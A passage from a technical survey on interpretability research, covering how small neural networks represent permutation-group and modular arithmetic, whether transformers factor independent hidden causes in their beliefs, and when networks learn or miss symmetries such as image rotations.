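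A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the difference is negative, so it misses some cases. A second neuron with opposite signs covers those, and the sum of the two is the absolute value of the difference. Stander and colleagues found that networks combine many such tests, each ruling out a set of answers, until only the right permutation remains.

In more than 99% of the neurons, sorting the permutations into the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the neuron's input, and in most neurons it removed almost all the variation. The team found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset explanation accounts for this improvement, because each neuron then detects both signs of the difference, but the matrix explanation does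 not predict it.

Coset neurons still look like irrep neurons in a Fourier analysis. In the card example, a function that is constant on each of the five cosets is determined by five numbers, one for each place. Permutations rearrange these numbers, and the five-dimensional space of such functions splits into the constant functions and the standard irrep. Subtracting the average leaves only the standard irrep, so a Fourier analysis finds a single irrep even if the network never multiplies two matrices.

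This argument does not cover every subgroup. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, and most coset functions contain several irreps. For a subgroup of ten elements, the function that marks its members splits almost equally between the two five-dimensional irreps, with a small remainder in the sign irrep. But the corresponding neurons concentrated on one of the two, and which one varied between runs. Stander and colleagues could not explain this, though they suspected that concentrating on one irrep increases the margin between right and wrong answers.

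### One structure behind both explanations

The two explanations in this dispute are compatible at the level of single neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that accounts for both. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) still cites the dispute as a reminder that even experts disagree about what a model has learned.

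The matrices of the standard irrep permute a set of five evenly spaced vectors. Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes a *ρ-set*. In their account, a neuron that receives permutations x and y has two vectors b and b′ from such a set, along with a vector a that it shares with other neurons. Up to scaling, its weights are

- bᵀρ(x)a for the first input,
- −aᵀρ(y)b′ for the second input,
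- −bᵀρ(z)b′ for each possible answer z.

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each expression is a single number. The first weight is a combination of the entries of ρ(x), so Fourier analysis finds one irrep. But ρ(x) only rearranges the five vectors, so the weight takes at most five values, one for each coset. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has this form exactly when it uses a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

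The new explanation also describes how neurons work together. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair (b, b′), and its total score for answer z is

−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′)).

At the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, so the first part of each term is the inner product of b and b′. This product is largest when b = b′, but the ReLU part is then zero, so the largest inner products drop out of the sum. Because of the minus sign, leaving them out makes the score high. For certain irreps, the team proved that the right answer always has the highest score.

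This structure explains why networks in the earlier experiments learned the standard irrep much more often than the other four-dimensional irrep. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other irrep needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had ranked the irreps by how often networks learned them, and their ranking matches the order of these set sizes. Wu and colleagues also observed that the matrices of Fourier coefficients have rank one, which He and colleagues later proved for networks with squared units.

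### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of a network's accuracy. One can always find the accuracy by testing every input, but this becomes impossible when there are too many inputs. A good explanation should provide a shortcut. The method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
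2. For each input, calculate a lower bound on the idealized network's margin.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealized network and the difference is at most 3, the real network still puts the right answer first. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because it makes the difference in step 3 large, which lowers the bound.

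In the ρ-set explanation, the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the idealized network has the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of permutations in S₅, and checking one pair is enough to find it. For a network with m neurons and a group of size |G|, the whole proof takes time proportional to m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for testing every pair.

The team trained 100 networks on S₅. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and the proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to test every pair. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network because it leaves many weights unspecified, so the proof had to assume their worst-case values. The team could not derive a useful bound from the matrix explanation either, since it does not specify how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

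Even the new explanation gave a bound of 0% for about half of the networks. In some of these, the vector a varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. The networks where a varied had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. Yet every network examined fitted both earlier descriptions of single neurons. The researchers could therefore identify the components in all the networks but explain the complete computation in only about half.

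Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from interventions. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results still seemed to support it. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. A low bound is not strong evidence against one either, because the proof method may set the bound too low.

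### The choice of Fourier transform

All these analyses searched for components of a group that the researchers had chosen in advance. Choosing the wrong group can hide the structure completely, as happened with multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier studies found that networks trained on this task use all frequencies at once, which suggested that their algorithm was harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of the Fourier transform for addition, which is the wrong one for multiplication.

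The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a cyclic group under multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding exponents. Researchers could see the network's components only after they chose the Fourier transform for this group, which shows that the input code has only a few frequencies and the neurons form clear clusters.

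### Approximate cosets

In the last of these studies, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits all follow one template. An obvious difficulty is that the integers modulo a prime have no subgroups under addition except the whole group and the one containing only zero, so there are no useful cosets.

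McCracken and colleagues solve this by relaxing the definition of a coset. At frequency 11 modulo 66, adding 6 to x turns the wave cos(2π · 11x/66) by exactly one full circle, so numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 form an exact coset. With the same frequency modulo 67, adding 6 turns the wave by 66/67 of a circle, so its value changes only slightly. The wave is positive at 0 and at the numbers up to 16 steps of 6 away in either direction, 33 numbers in all. They call such a sequence of evenly spaced numbers an *approximate coset*.

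Each frequency provides a different approximate coset that contains the right answer, and combining several of them singles it out. The Chinese Remainder Theorem finds a number in a similar way, by intersecting exact cosets. For m randomly chosen frequencies and a modulus n, the team proved that the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ (here a number between 0 and 1, not an irrep) if

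m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 67, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.4. So with four frequencies, the right answer scores 4 and has at least a 50% chance of leading by more than 0.4.

The experiments covered ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron was fitted well by a single wave. In ordinary networks, replacing all the neurons with fitted waves could preserve perfect accuracy at every depth. The later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b.

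A network that uses approximate cosets modulo 67 divides the task into real components, because every frequency it uses is a true irrep of the group. But its neurons do not compute the remainder modulo 6. With exact cosets, the classes of two numbers determine the class of their sum. Remainders modulo 6 do not always do this when numbers are added modulo 67. For example, 66 and 1 leave remainders 0 and 1 on division by 6, so their sum should leave remainder 1, but 66 + 1 wraps around to 0, which leaves remainder 0. The angles of the wave add correctly even when the sum wraps around.

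The approximation usefully summarizes how networks combine frequencies, and it fits the finding that they prefer exact cosets modulo 66. But it is weak evidence of factorization, because any cosine wave is positive on an arc of its circle, so a neuron that follows a single wave automatically responds to an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues also propose that networks use such structures for every group, but they tested only cyclic groups. They rely on the coset explanation of Stander and colleagues for permutations, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete.

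For composite moduli, McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between neurons whose frequencies matched exact cosets and those whose didn't. Someone who identified these classes without knowing the modulus could therefore easily mistake an approximate division for a real one, and would have to check whether the values repeat exactly to tell the two apart. At frequency 11, the wave passes through only six different angles if the modulus is 66, but through 67 if the modulus is 67.

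## Do networks separate independent hidden causes when nothing tells them to?

When a network learns to add numbers or compose permutations, researchers know the task's symmetry group in advance. A language model instead learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and several hidden causes can shape each token at once, such as a document's topic and language. In this setting, researchers use "factor" to mean an independent hidden cause, not part of a symmetry group. They ask whether a network trained only to predict the next token will still represent each cause separately. Shai and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in early 2026.

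### What a network has to track

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B it either emits a 0 and returns to A or emits a 1 and stays, again with equal probability. An observer sees only the outputs. If both states are equally likely at first, seeing a 1 lowers the probability of A to 1/3, and seeing a second 1 lowers it to 1/4. A 0 at any point shows the process is now in A.

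After the first 1, the probabilities of the two states are (1/3, 2/3). Shai and colleagues call such a list a *predictive vector*, because it contains everything in the past outputs that helps to predict future ones. After each new output x, the observer updates the vector η by

η′ = ηTₓ / sum(ηTₓ).

The entry in row s and column s′ of the matrix Tₓ is the probability that a process in state s emits x and moves to s′. Dividing by the sum of the entries makes the new probabilities add up to one.

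Language models seem to encode such vectors. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open models with the outputs of 40 hidden processes. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the predictive vectors. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a probe can also read the probabilities of a planted hidden variable from a model trained on natural-looking text. Both tests involved one process at a time, so neither shows how a network would encode several at once.

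Now suppose that two of the two-state processes run side by side, and the observer sees one token for each pair of outputs. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and the second process are in state A. If the two are independent, the four joint states have probabilities

ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and (1 − a)(1 − b).

A joint code stores these four numbers, while a factored code stores only a and b. With N processes of three states each, the joint code needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions because the numbers of states multiply, and the factored code needs 2N because each process adds two dimensions.

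The factored code loses nothing if the matrix for every token is a *tensor product*,

Tₓ = T₁,ₓ ⊗ T₂,ₓ,

which means that the probability of each joint move is the product of the probabilities of the separate moves. Applying such a matrix to a product of two predictive vectors gives another product:

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁,ₓ ⊗ T₂,ₓ) = η₁T₁,ₓ ⊗ η₂T₂,ₓ.

Beliefs that start out independent therefore stay independent, and a network can update each one separately. This conditional independence is exact, but it still allows one process to influence another, as long as the observed tokens account for the influence.

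### Five processes behind 432 tokens

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on five processes at once. Three were copies of Mess3, which has three hidden states and three output symbols, and two were copies of Bloch Walk, which has four output symbols. No finite set of hidden states reproduces Bloch Walk exactly, but its predictive vector, like Mess3's, varies in just two dimensions. The team encoded each combination of five symbols as a single token, for a total of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence. The input didn't show which tokens shared a symbol.

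A joint code for these processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored code varies in 10. The main network had four layers with 120 activations each and trained on sequences of eight tokens. The team counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the last layer's activations. By this measure, an ideal factored code needs 10 directions and an ideal joint code needs 135. The network started at about 100, dropped below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11. Linear regression recovered all five predictive vectors from the activations.

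To test whether each process had its own subspace, the researchers varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed. They counted the directions each process used on its own and the directions all five used together. In the trained network, the separate counts added up to 14 and the combined count was 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. The researchers also measured the angles between subspaces. For all ten pairs of processes, the two main directions of one became nearly perpendicular to those of the other, while the weaker directions continued to overlap.

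The separation was already present in the token embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector. After training, these vectors varied in only about 12 dimensions, as expected if the network arranged tokens by their hidden symbols. Three symbols form a triangle, which has two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which has three, so three triangles and two tetrahedra have 12 dimensions in total.

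The training objective offers a partial explanation. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so

ln p(token) = ln p₁(symbol 1) + … + ln p₅(symbol 5).

A network that predicts perfectly has scores equal to these logarithms, up to a constant, so its scores contain a separate term for each process and no terms for combinations. Because the outputs of a random process have definite odds, adding mixed components to the scores would distort the predicted odds. In modular addition, by contrast, mixed components lower the loss by widening the margin.

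This reasoning applies best to the last layer, where the team counted dimensions. It also limits what the experiment can show, because in all five processes the predictive vector corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of the next symbol. The results therefore cannot distinguish a network that tracks hidden states from one that encodes only the next-symbol probabilities for each process.

### Other networks and dependent processes

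Transformers learned the factored code even when they had room for the joint code. The main network was too narrow for the joint code, which needs 135 dimensions even at the 95% threshold, so a lack of space could have forced it to factor. But transformers with up to 480 activations per layer, more than enough for all 242 dimensions of the joint code, also factored. None of these networks trained with weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain the result either. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

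In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbol from one process changed the rules of the next. The processes were no longer independent, but their matrices were still tensor products. The transformer again learned a code with about ten dimensions. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary forward, showed the same pattern more weakly.

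| Network | Processes | Directions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, width 120 | Independent | 11 |
| Transformer, width 120 | Chain | 10 |
| Recurrent network, width 32 | Independent | about 10 |
| Recurrent network, width 64 | Independent | about 16 |

A recurrent network of width 256 also had room for the joint code, but its activations were still much closer to the factored prediction. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain, spread their activations over more directions even at width 32. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the differences come from the architectures or from how they train.

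### When separate beliefs lose information

The same team then passed the tokens through a noisy channel that replaced some of them at random. The noise links the beliefs about different processes, because each token is informative about either all of them or none. Suppose two hidden causes are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token indicates that both are 1. If the token has an even chance of being noise, each cause is 1 with a probability of 0.75. Treating the causes separately, as a factored code must, gives a probability of 0.75², or about 0.56, that both are 1. The correct probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63.

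The researchers tried noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, even though a larger code would have predicted better. With up to 5% noise, they stayed near ten dimensions. With 10% or more, they gradually spread into more dimensions as the loss fell. Even with half of the tokens randomized, the final code was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

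Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, and this makes them optimistic in the debate over whether ordinary training leaves networks with broken internal structure. A more general explanation could be that gradient descent first learns whichever component reduces the error most, as it did in the group tasks that Marchetti and colleagues studied. If the separate beliefs account for most of what is predictable here, and the correlations between them for little, gradient descent would learn a factored code first and a larger one later. The noise experiment fits both explanations.

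### Processes that influence each other

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a random process whose rules depend on the other agent's last output. The observer's beliefs about the two agents still factor, but the belief about one of them must include its latest action, which the other has not yet received. If that agent has s hidden states and m possible actions, and the other has r hidden states, the joint code needs rsm − 1 dimensions and the factored code r + sm − 2.

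In small transformers trained on two such agents, linear probes explained at least 99.2% of the variance in both beliefs. High scores alone prove little here, because in a version with the agents' roles swapped, probes explained at least 83% of the variance before any training. An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, which closed about 98% of the gap between the network's predictions and those of an ideal observer with the same altered beliefs. This required estimating how the beliefs shape the activations. Working backwards from the probes was less reliable, because the probes sometimes picked up weak directions with little influence on the predictions.

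The team also trained transformers on two to five agents that passed messages around a ring. For five agents, the factored code has 40 dimensions and the joint code has 59,048. With three or more agents, the networks needed as many directions to capture 95% of the variance as an ideal factored code would, give or take one. An ideal joint code would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions for three, four and five agents.

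Two of their findings limit the result. Edits worked less well when one of the two agents was a version of the two-state process with states A and B. In one such loop, editing the belief about the partner left the predictions further from the target than making no edit. The researchers do not know why. In another experiment they hid one agent's outputs, so an observer had to sum over the possible values of every hidden symbol. A sum of tensor products is usually not a tensor product, so the beliefs no longer factor. In theory, the required number of dimensions rises from 8 to about 22. The trained networks used 16 directions on average when they received both agents' outputs and 27 when they received only one agent's.

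Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that one can describe any pair of output streams as two agents in feedback. A description in separate parts therefore always exists, and the useful question is whether it uses fewer dimensions than a joint one. Some data allow several such descriptions, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer would learn. In all of these experiments, the researchers built the processes themselves and knew what to look for.

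### Many tasks at once

Kinds of training other than prediction can also separate hidden causes. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks that answer many yes-or-no questions about the same hidden point. The point has D coordinates, and each question is about which side of a line (or, in higher dimensions, a flat boundary) the point is on. No question asks for a coordinate directly. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function.

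The theorem relies on the fact that a well-calibrated probability reveals a distance. Let μ be the best estimate of the point after t measurements with noise level σ. If a boundary consists of the points x with c · x = b, where c has length 1, then the probability that the point lies on the "yes" side is

Φ(√t (c · μ − b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a probability of 0.84 means that the estimate is one standard error beyond the boundary. In a plane, the distances to two lines that cross are enough to locate a point, while the distances to two parallel lines are not. In general, the answers determine μ if there are at least D questions and their boundaries face in D independent directions. The noise has to be greater than zero. Without it every probability would be 0 or 1, which reveals the side but not the distance.

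Vafidis and colleagues prove that any optimal network must then contain the estimate μ, and that a linear readout can closely approximate it when the output function is S-shaped. If the number of random questions is much larger than D, the directions for different coordinates also become perpendicular. But random boundaries face all directions equally, so the same is true for any other set of perpendicular axes. The network therefore represents the hidden space without distortion but does not single out the original coordinates.

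The experiments agreed with the theory. For points in a plane, the researchers fitted a linear readout of the coordinates on three quadrants and tested it on the fourth. It explained 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% when they fitted it on all four. Readouts performed poorly when there were fewer questions than coordinates. In transformers, the directions became nearly perpendicular once the number of questions reached D, while recurrent networks needed many more. Adding noise during training also helped, and with more of it, networks trained on three questions did as well as others trained on twelve.

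Noise inside the network may have a similar effect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty that imitates noisy units. When a task required mixing two of its independent factors before processing them, the networks mixed them as early as possible and then kept the results in separate modules.

In the networks of Vafidis and colleagues, single units responded to both coordinates even though the coordinates had separate directions, so looking at one unit at a time would have missed the separation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes the same point about other networks, but it also reports that some pairs of tasks stayed mixed even under the best linear transformation the researchers could find.

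### What separate beliefs can cost

Hidden causes that start out independent can become linked once an observer sees their effects. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two hidden switches are in the same position. When the lamp is on, each switch is still equally likely to be up or down, so an observer who keeps a separate belief about each switch learns nothing. If a later clue makes it 90% likely that the left switch is up, an observer who remembers the link will put the right switch at 90% too, while the observer with separate beliefs will leave it at 50%.

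Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, turns this loss into a measure. *Factorization regret* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs of two observers about the variable that matters for the task:

D(joint ‖ naive) = Σᵣ joint(r) ln [joint(r) / naive(r)].

The joint observer tracks all combinations of the hidden variables, and the naive observer updates a separate belief about each. For the right-hand switch, the regret is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

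The Cognitive Gridworld test environment has one or more hidden variables that stay fixed during an episode. Together they determine the probabilities of binary observations, from which the network has to infer the value of one hidden variable. Regret is zero with a single variable and grows with the number of interacting variables. Schwarcz compared an LSTM that learned all of its weights with echo state networks, whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only the output layer learns. The LSTM matched the joint observer, while the echo state networks levelled off at the naive observer's accuracy, even when they had as many trainable parameters as the LSTM.

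Separate beliefs also produced confident mistakes. In a sizeable share of episodes with two variables, both the naive observer and the echo state networks misinterpreted the evidence, and further observations pushed their belief in the right answer below chance. So a network that keeps its variables separate may be easy to interpret but still make errors that more evidence makes worse.

In another experiment, the network had to learn from rewards how the variables interact. Each variable had its own learned vectors, which determined how it interacted with any other variable. Schwarcz set aside 10% of the variables for testing. At most one of these appeared in each training episode, and never as the one to infer. The test episodes contained only these variables, so every combination was new to the network. The network succeeded only if it had trained in a world with enough different variables.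 In smaller worlds, it learned the training variables but could not generalize. Schwarcz used only two variables at a time and told the network which two were relevant, so the experiment did not test whether a network can discover the variables.

### Hidden causes that are also symmetries

Hidden causes and symmetry factors coincide in part of the experiment by Shai and colleagues. Renaming Mess3's three states and its symbols in a cycle doesn't change the process, so three copies have the symmetry group Z₃ × Z₃ × Z₃. Beliefs about their 27 joint states vary in 26 dimensions, of which 6 belong to pure components and 20 to mixed ones. The factored code uses only the 6 pure dimensions, whereas most neurons in networks trained on group composition should be mixed.

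Z₃ × Z₃ × Z₃ splits into three factors in many ways, but the factors' random moves are independent only in the original split. For example, one could replace the state of the second process with the sum of the first two states. This sum changes whenever the first process moves, so it does not evolve independently.

However, this agreement depends on what the network observes. The noisy channel preserves the symmetry of the Mess3 processes because it replaces tokens without favouring any symbol. But it also makes beliefs about the processes depend on each other, and at high noise levels the networks did not keep to the factored code. So evidence that networks separate hidden causes applies to symmetry factors only when each factor belongs to its own process and the observations keep the processes independent.

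In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) describe a case of both kinds of structure in ordinary language models. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. Counting the sentences since the last language switch and since the last topic change gives two timers, one with three values and one with four. The pair repeats every 12 sentences, so a model could in principle track both with a single counter that cycles through 12 values.

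The ten models tested kept the timers partly separate. For each timer, the researchers found the plane through the average activations for three of its values. Removing the language plane cut the accuracy of a newly trained probe for the language timer from 89.7% to 42.6% (chance is 33.3%), while removing the topic plane left the accuracy at 88.8%. The topic timer was harder to read, with a probe accuracy of 48.6%, but it showed the same pattern. But the planes were not perpendicular. The smallest angle between them averaged 53.9 degrees, compared with 79.7 degrees for unrelated planes, and each plane held some information about the other timer.

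The causes were also easier to separate in these documents than in the 432 tokens, because a change of language and a change of topic leave different traces in the text. The models may not use the planes that Zhang and Marin-Llobet found. Moving the activations from one timer value to another changed the probe's output as intended in 94.2% of cases, but moving the language timer from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect of its own on whether the models continued in English or German.

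## When does training miss a symmetry or represent it in pieces?

In most of the experiments where networks represented hidden causes separately, the causes varied freely and the training data covered their combinations well. Everyday data have gaps, as in the example Perin and Deny (2024) give in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* of a child who handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few angles. A network trained on data with similar gaps may fail to apply a symmetry where the data do not show it. Even with complete data, a network may produce symmetric outputs from internal parts that do not share the symmetry.

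The research on missing views covers one product factor, the cyclic group of image rotations, and a hidden cause with no group of its own, object identity. The research on internal parts covers mirror symmetry, whose group has only two elements, and visual features such as a mouth or a stem, which are closer to hidden causes than to product factors.

### A digit never shown upright

Perin and Deny rotated every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to eight angles 45 degrees apart, keeping its label the same. They then removed all upright images of one digit, for example 5, from the training data and left the other nine digits complete. A network that had learned from those nine digits that rotation never changes the label could recognize an upright 5 after seeing 5s only at the other seven angles.

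The experiment used three networks: a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to all the units in the next layer; a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image; and a small vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. All three classified new images about as accurately as training images when the digit and angle had appeared together in training. Their accuracy was much lower on the upright images of the missing digit, averaged over all ten choices of that digit. It did not improve with more than 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, so there was no sign of grokking.

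Training on more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks recognized the missing upright pose. But the training data then include images only a few degrees from upright, so a network can classify an upright 5 because it resembles a slightly tilted one.

### Predicting a label from similar images

To explain these results, Perin and Deny turned to the theory of infinitely wide networks. If such a network trains on squared error, its average prediction over random starting weights is the same as that of *kernel regression*, a much simpler method. A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x from its similarity to each training input xᵢ,

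f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with weights αᵢ that make f match all the training labels. For an infinitely wide network, the architecture determines the kernel, and training does not change it.

Suppose two classes, labeled +1 and −1, each consist of one image in N orientations. If the 2N images form a ring in which the classes alternate, and the similarity between two images depends only on the number of steps between them, then each row of the similarity matrix K is a shifted copy of the row above. One image is unlabeled, and the regression has to predict its label.

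Kernel regression picks the value that makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible, where y lists all 2N labels, including the predicted one. This quantity is large when similar images have very different labels. Let t be the list of true labels, alternately +1 and −1, and let e be 1 at the missing image and 0 elsewhere. If the true label is +1 and the prediction is 1 − ε, then y = t − εe. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

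ε = (eᵀK⁻¹t) / (eᵀK⁻¹e).

The ring structure makes both parts easy to calculate. The eigenvectors of K are Fourier waves around the ring, the irreps of the cyclic group that moves every image one place along. The alternating labels form the fastest wave, with frequency N and eigenvalue λ_N. Therefore K⁻¹t = t/λ_N, and the numerator is 1/λ_N. The denominator is a diagonal entry of K⁻¹. All the diagonal entries are equal, so each of them is the average of the eigenvalues of K⁻¹. The result is

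error = (1/λ_N) / average(1/λ),

which Perin and Deny call the *spectral error*. The predicted label has the right sign if the error is less than 1. They also prove a more general formula for any finite group, including groups in which the order of operations matters.

### Two digits in two orientations

The smallest useful case has four images, a 4 and a 6, each upright and upside down. The label of the upright 4 is missing. Let each image have similarity 1 with itself, a with both images of the other digit, and b with the other orientation of its own digit. The eigenvalues of K are

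The values are 1 + 2a + b for the constant wave, 1 − b for each of the two waves in between, and 1 − 2a + b for the alternating wave.

| | Digits that look alike | Digits that look different |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between a 4 and a 6 (a) | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Similarity between orientations of one digit (b) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.2 |
| 1/λ for the alternating wave | 5.00 | 0.83 |
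| Average of 1/λ | 2.07 | 1.20 |
| Error | 2.42 | 0.70 |
| Predicted label (correct: +1) | −1.42 | +0.30 |

The first column is realistic, since an upside-down 4 can look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Fitting the three known labels gives each 6 a weight of −2.23 and the upside-down 4 a weight of 3.45. The prediction for the upright 4 is then

2 × 0.55 × (−2.23) + 0.30 × 3.45 ≈ −1.42,

so the regression classifies it as a 6. In the second column the answer is right, though far from the target of +1.

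Both columns have the same symmetry. Turning all four images upside down gives the same set of images, and every label stays correct. Only the similarities differ, so they must account for the different outcomes. If a 4 and a 6 have a similarity of 0.55, the prediction is right only when the two orientations of a digit have a similarity above about 0.63. That threshold falls to about 0.16 if a 4 and a 6 have a similarity of 0.10.

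The formula also explains why more angles help. With many angles, neighbouring orientations of a digit are almost identical, so waves that distinguish them have very small eigenvalues. These small eigenvalues raise the average of 1/λ, which lowers the error. Greater distance between the classes also lowers the error, by raising λ_N.

### From the ring to real digits

Images of real digits do not form a perfect ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities between all pairs of images the same number of steps apart and applied the formula to those averages. They admit that nothing justifies this step in advance. But across many pairs of digits in eight orientations, the formula closely tracked the exact error of an infinitely wide perceptron. It also matched the behaviour of deeper perceptrons and of an ordinary trained network of finite width.

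They then extended the method to all ten digits, with 13 original images of each, by averaging the predictions for pairs of images. Both the predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained perceptron with two hidden layers rose gradually with the number of angles. The perceptron's accuracy did not jump above the prediction at any point, although it should have if the network had learned that rotation does not affect the label.

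The theory also covers networks with a symmetry built in. Some convolutional networks average each filter's output over the entire image before they classify it. Shifting an image doesn't change these averages, so its shifted versions are as similar to one another as each is to itself. In the four-image example, this means b = 1, so the eigenvalue 1 − b is zero, the average of 1/λ is infinite and the error is zero. A convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer has no such guarantee, and it failed to extend shifts to the missing cases.

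The results for rotations were less clear. The network with averaging made only small errors on missing orientations, although its architecture does not guarantee that it will generalize to them. Perin and Deny suggest that averaging helps the network match local patterns, such as short strokes, that rotated copies of a digit share. A version whose filters did not overlap misclassified some digits. The formula also fitted networks with averaging less well than the others.

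A network that relies on similarity needs many more examples when a task has several product factors. Eight angles and ten hues, for instance, give 80 versions of every object. A network that represented angle and hue separately might learn them from the 18 individual values, but one that depends on similar examples needs some near each of the 80 combinations. Abbas and Deny found in 2023 that vision networks do especially badly on combined changes, such as rotation together with a change of size. Perin and Deny suggest that the growing number of combinations could explain this.

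### Showing every case

Someone who knows the symmetry in advance can fill gaps in the training data with *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Full augmentation adds every copy that the group can produce. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that full augmentation makes the average output of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks exactly equivariant, though the individual networks need not be. The average is equivariant throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

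*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) shows that the result does not depend on infinite width. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.9 and its mirror image a score of 0.7. Mirroring the network's weights produces a twin that gives the scores 0.7 and 0.9. If both sets of weights are equally likely at the start, and the data contain each image and its mirror image equally often, training changes the twins in matching ways, so they remain equally likely. Their average score is 0.8 for both images, although neither network is invariant.

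This argument applies to stochastic gradient descent with randomly chosen transformations and to continuous groups, such as rotations by any angle. It requires that the distribution of starting weights has the symmetry and that the architecture does not favour some transformations over others. Convolutional filters with a lopsided shape, for example, break the second condition.

Gerken and Kessel tested the effect on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees doesn't change its energy. They trained up to 10,000 networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid, then gave them random inputs far outside the training data. The predictions of single networks varied across the four rotations by about 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks.

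The differences were smaller in classification. Gerken and Kessel trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits, which were not in the training data. A single network gave the same answer for 12.8 of the 16 orientations on average, and an ensemble of 100 networks did so for 15.2. A network with rotation built into its architecture reached 15.1 rather than 16 because rotating a grid of pixels by small angles introduces errors.

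Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small networks on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. On photographs of animals and vehicles, an ensemble with symmetric filters gave the same answer for an average of 3.89 of the four orientations. The average was 3.66 with asymmetric filters, or 3.82 if the starting weights had the symmetry. The ensembles with asymmetric filters did better than the theory can explain.

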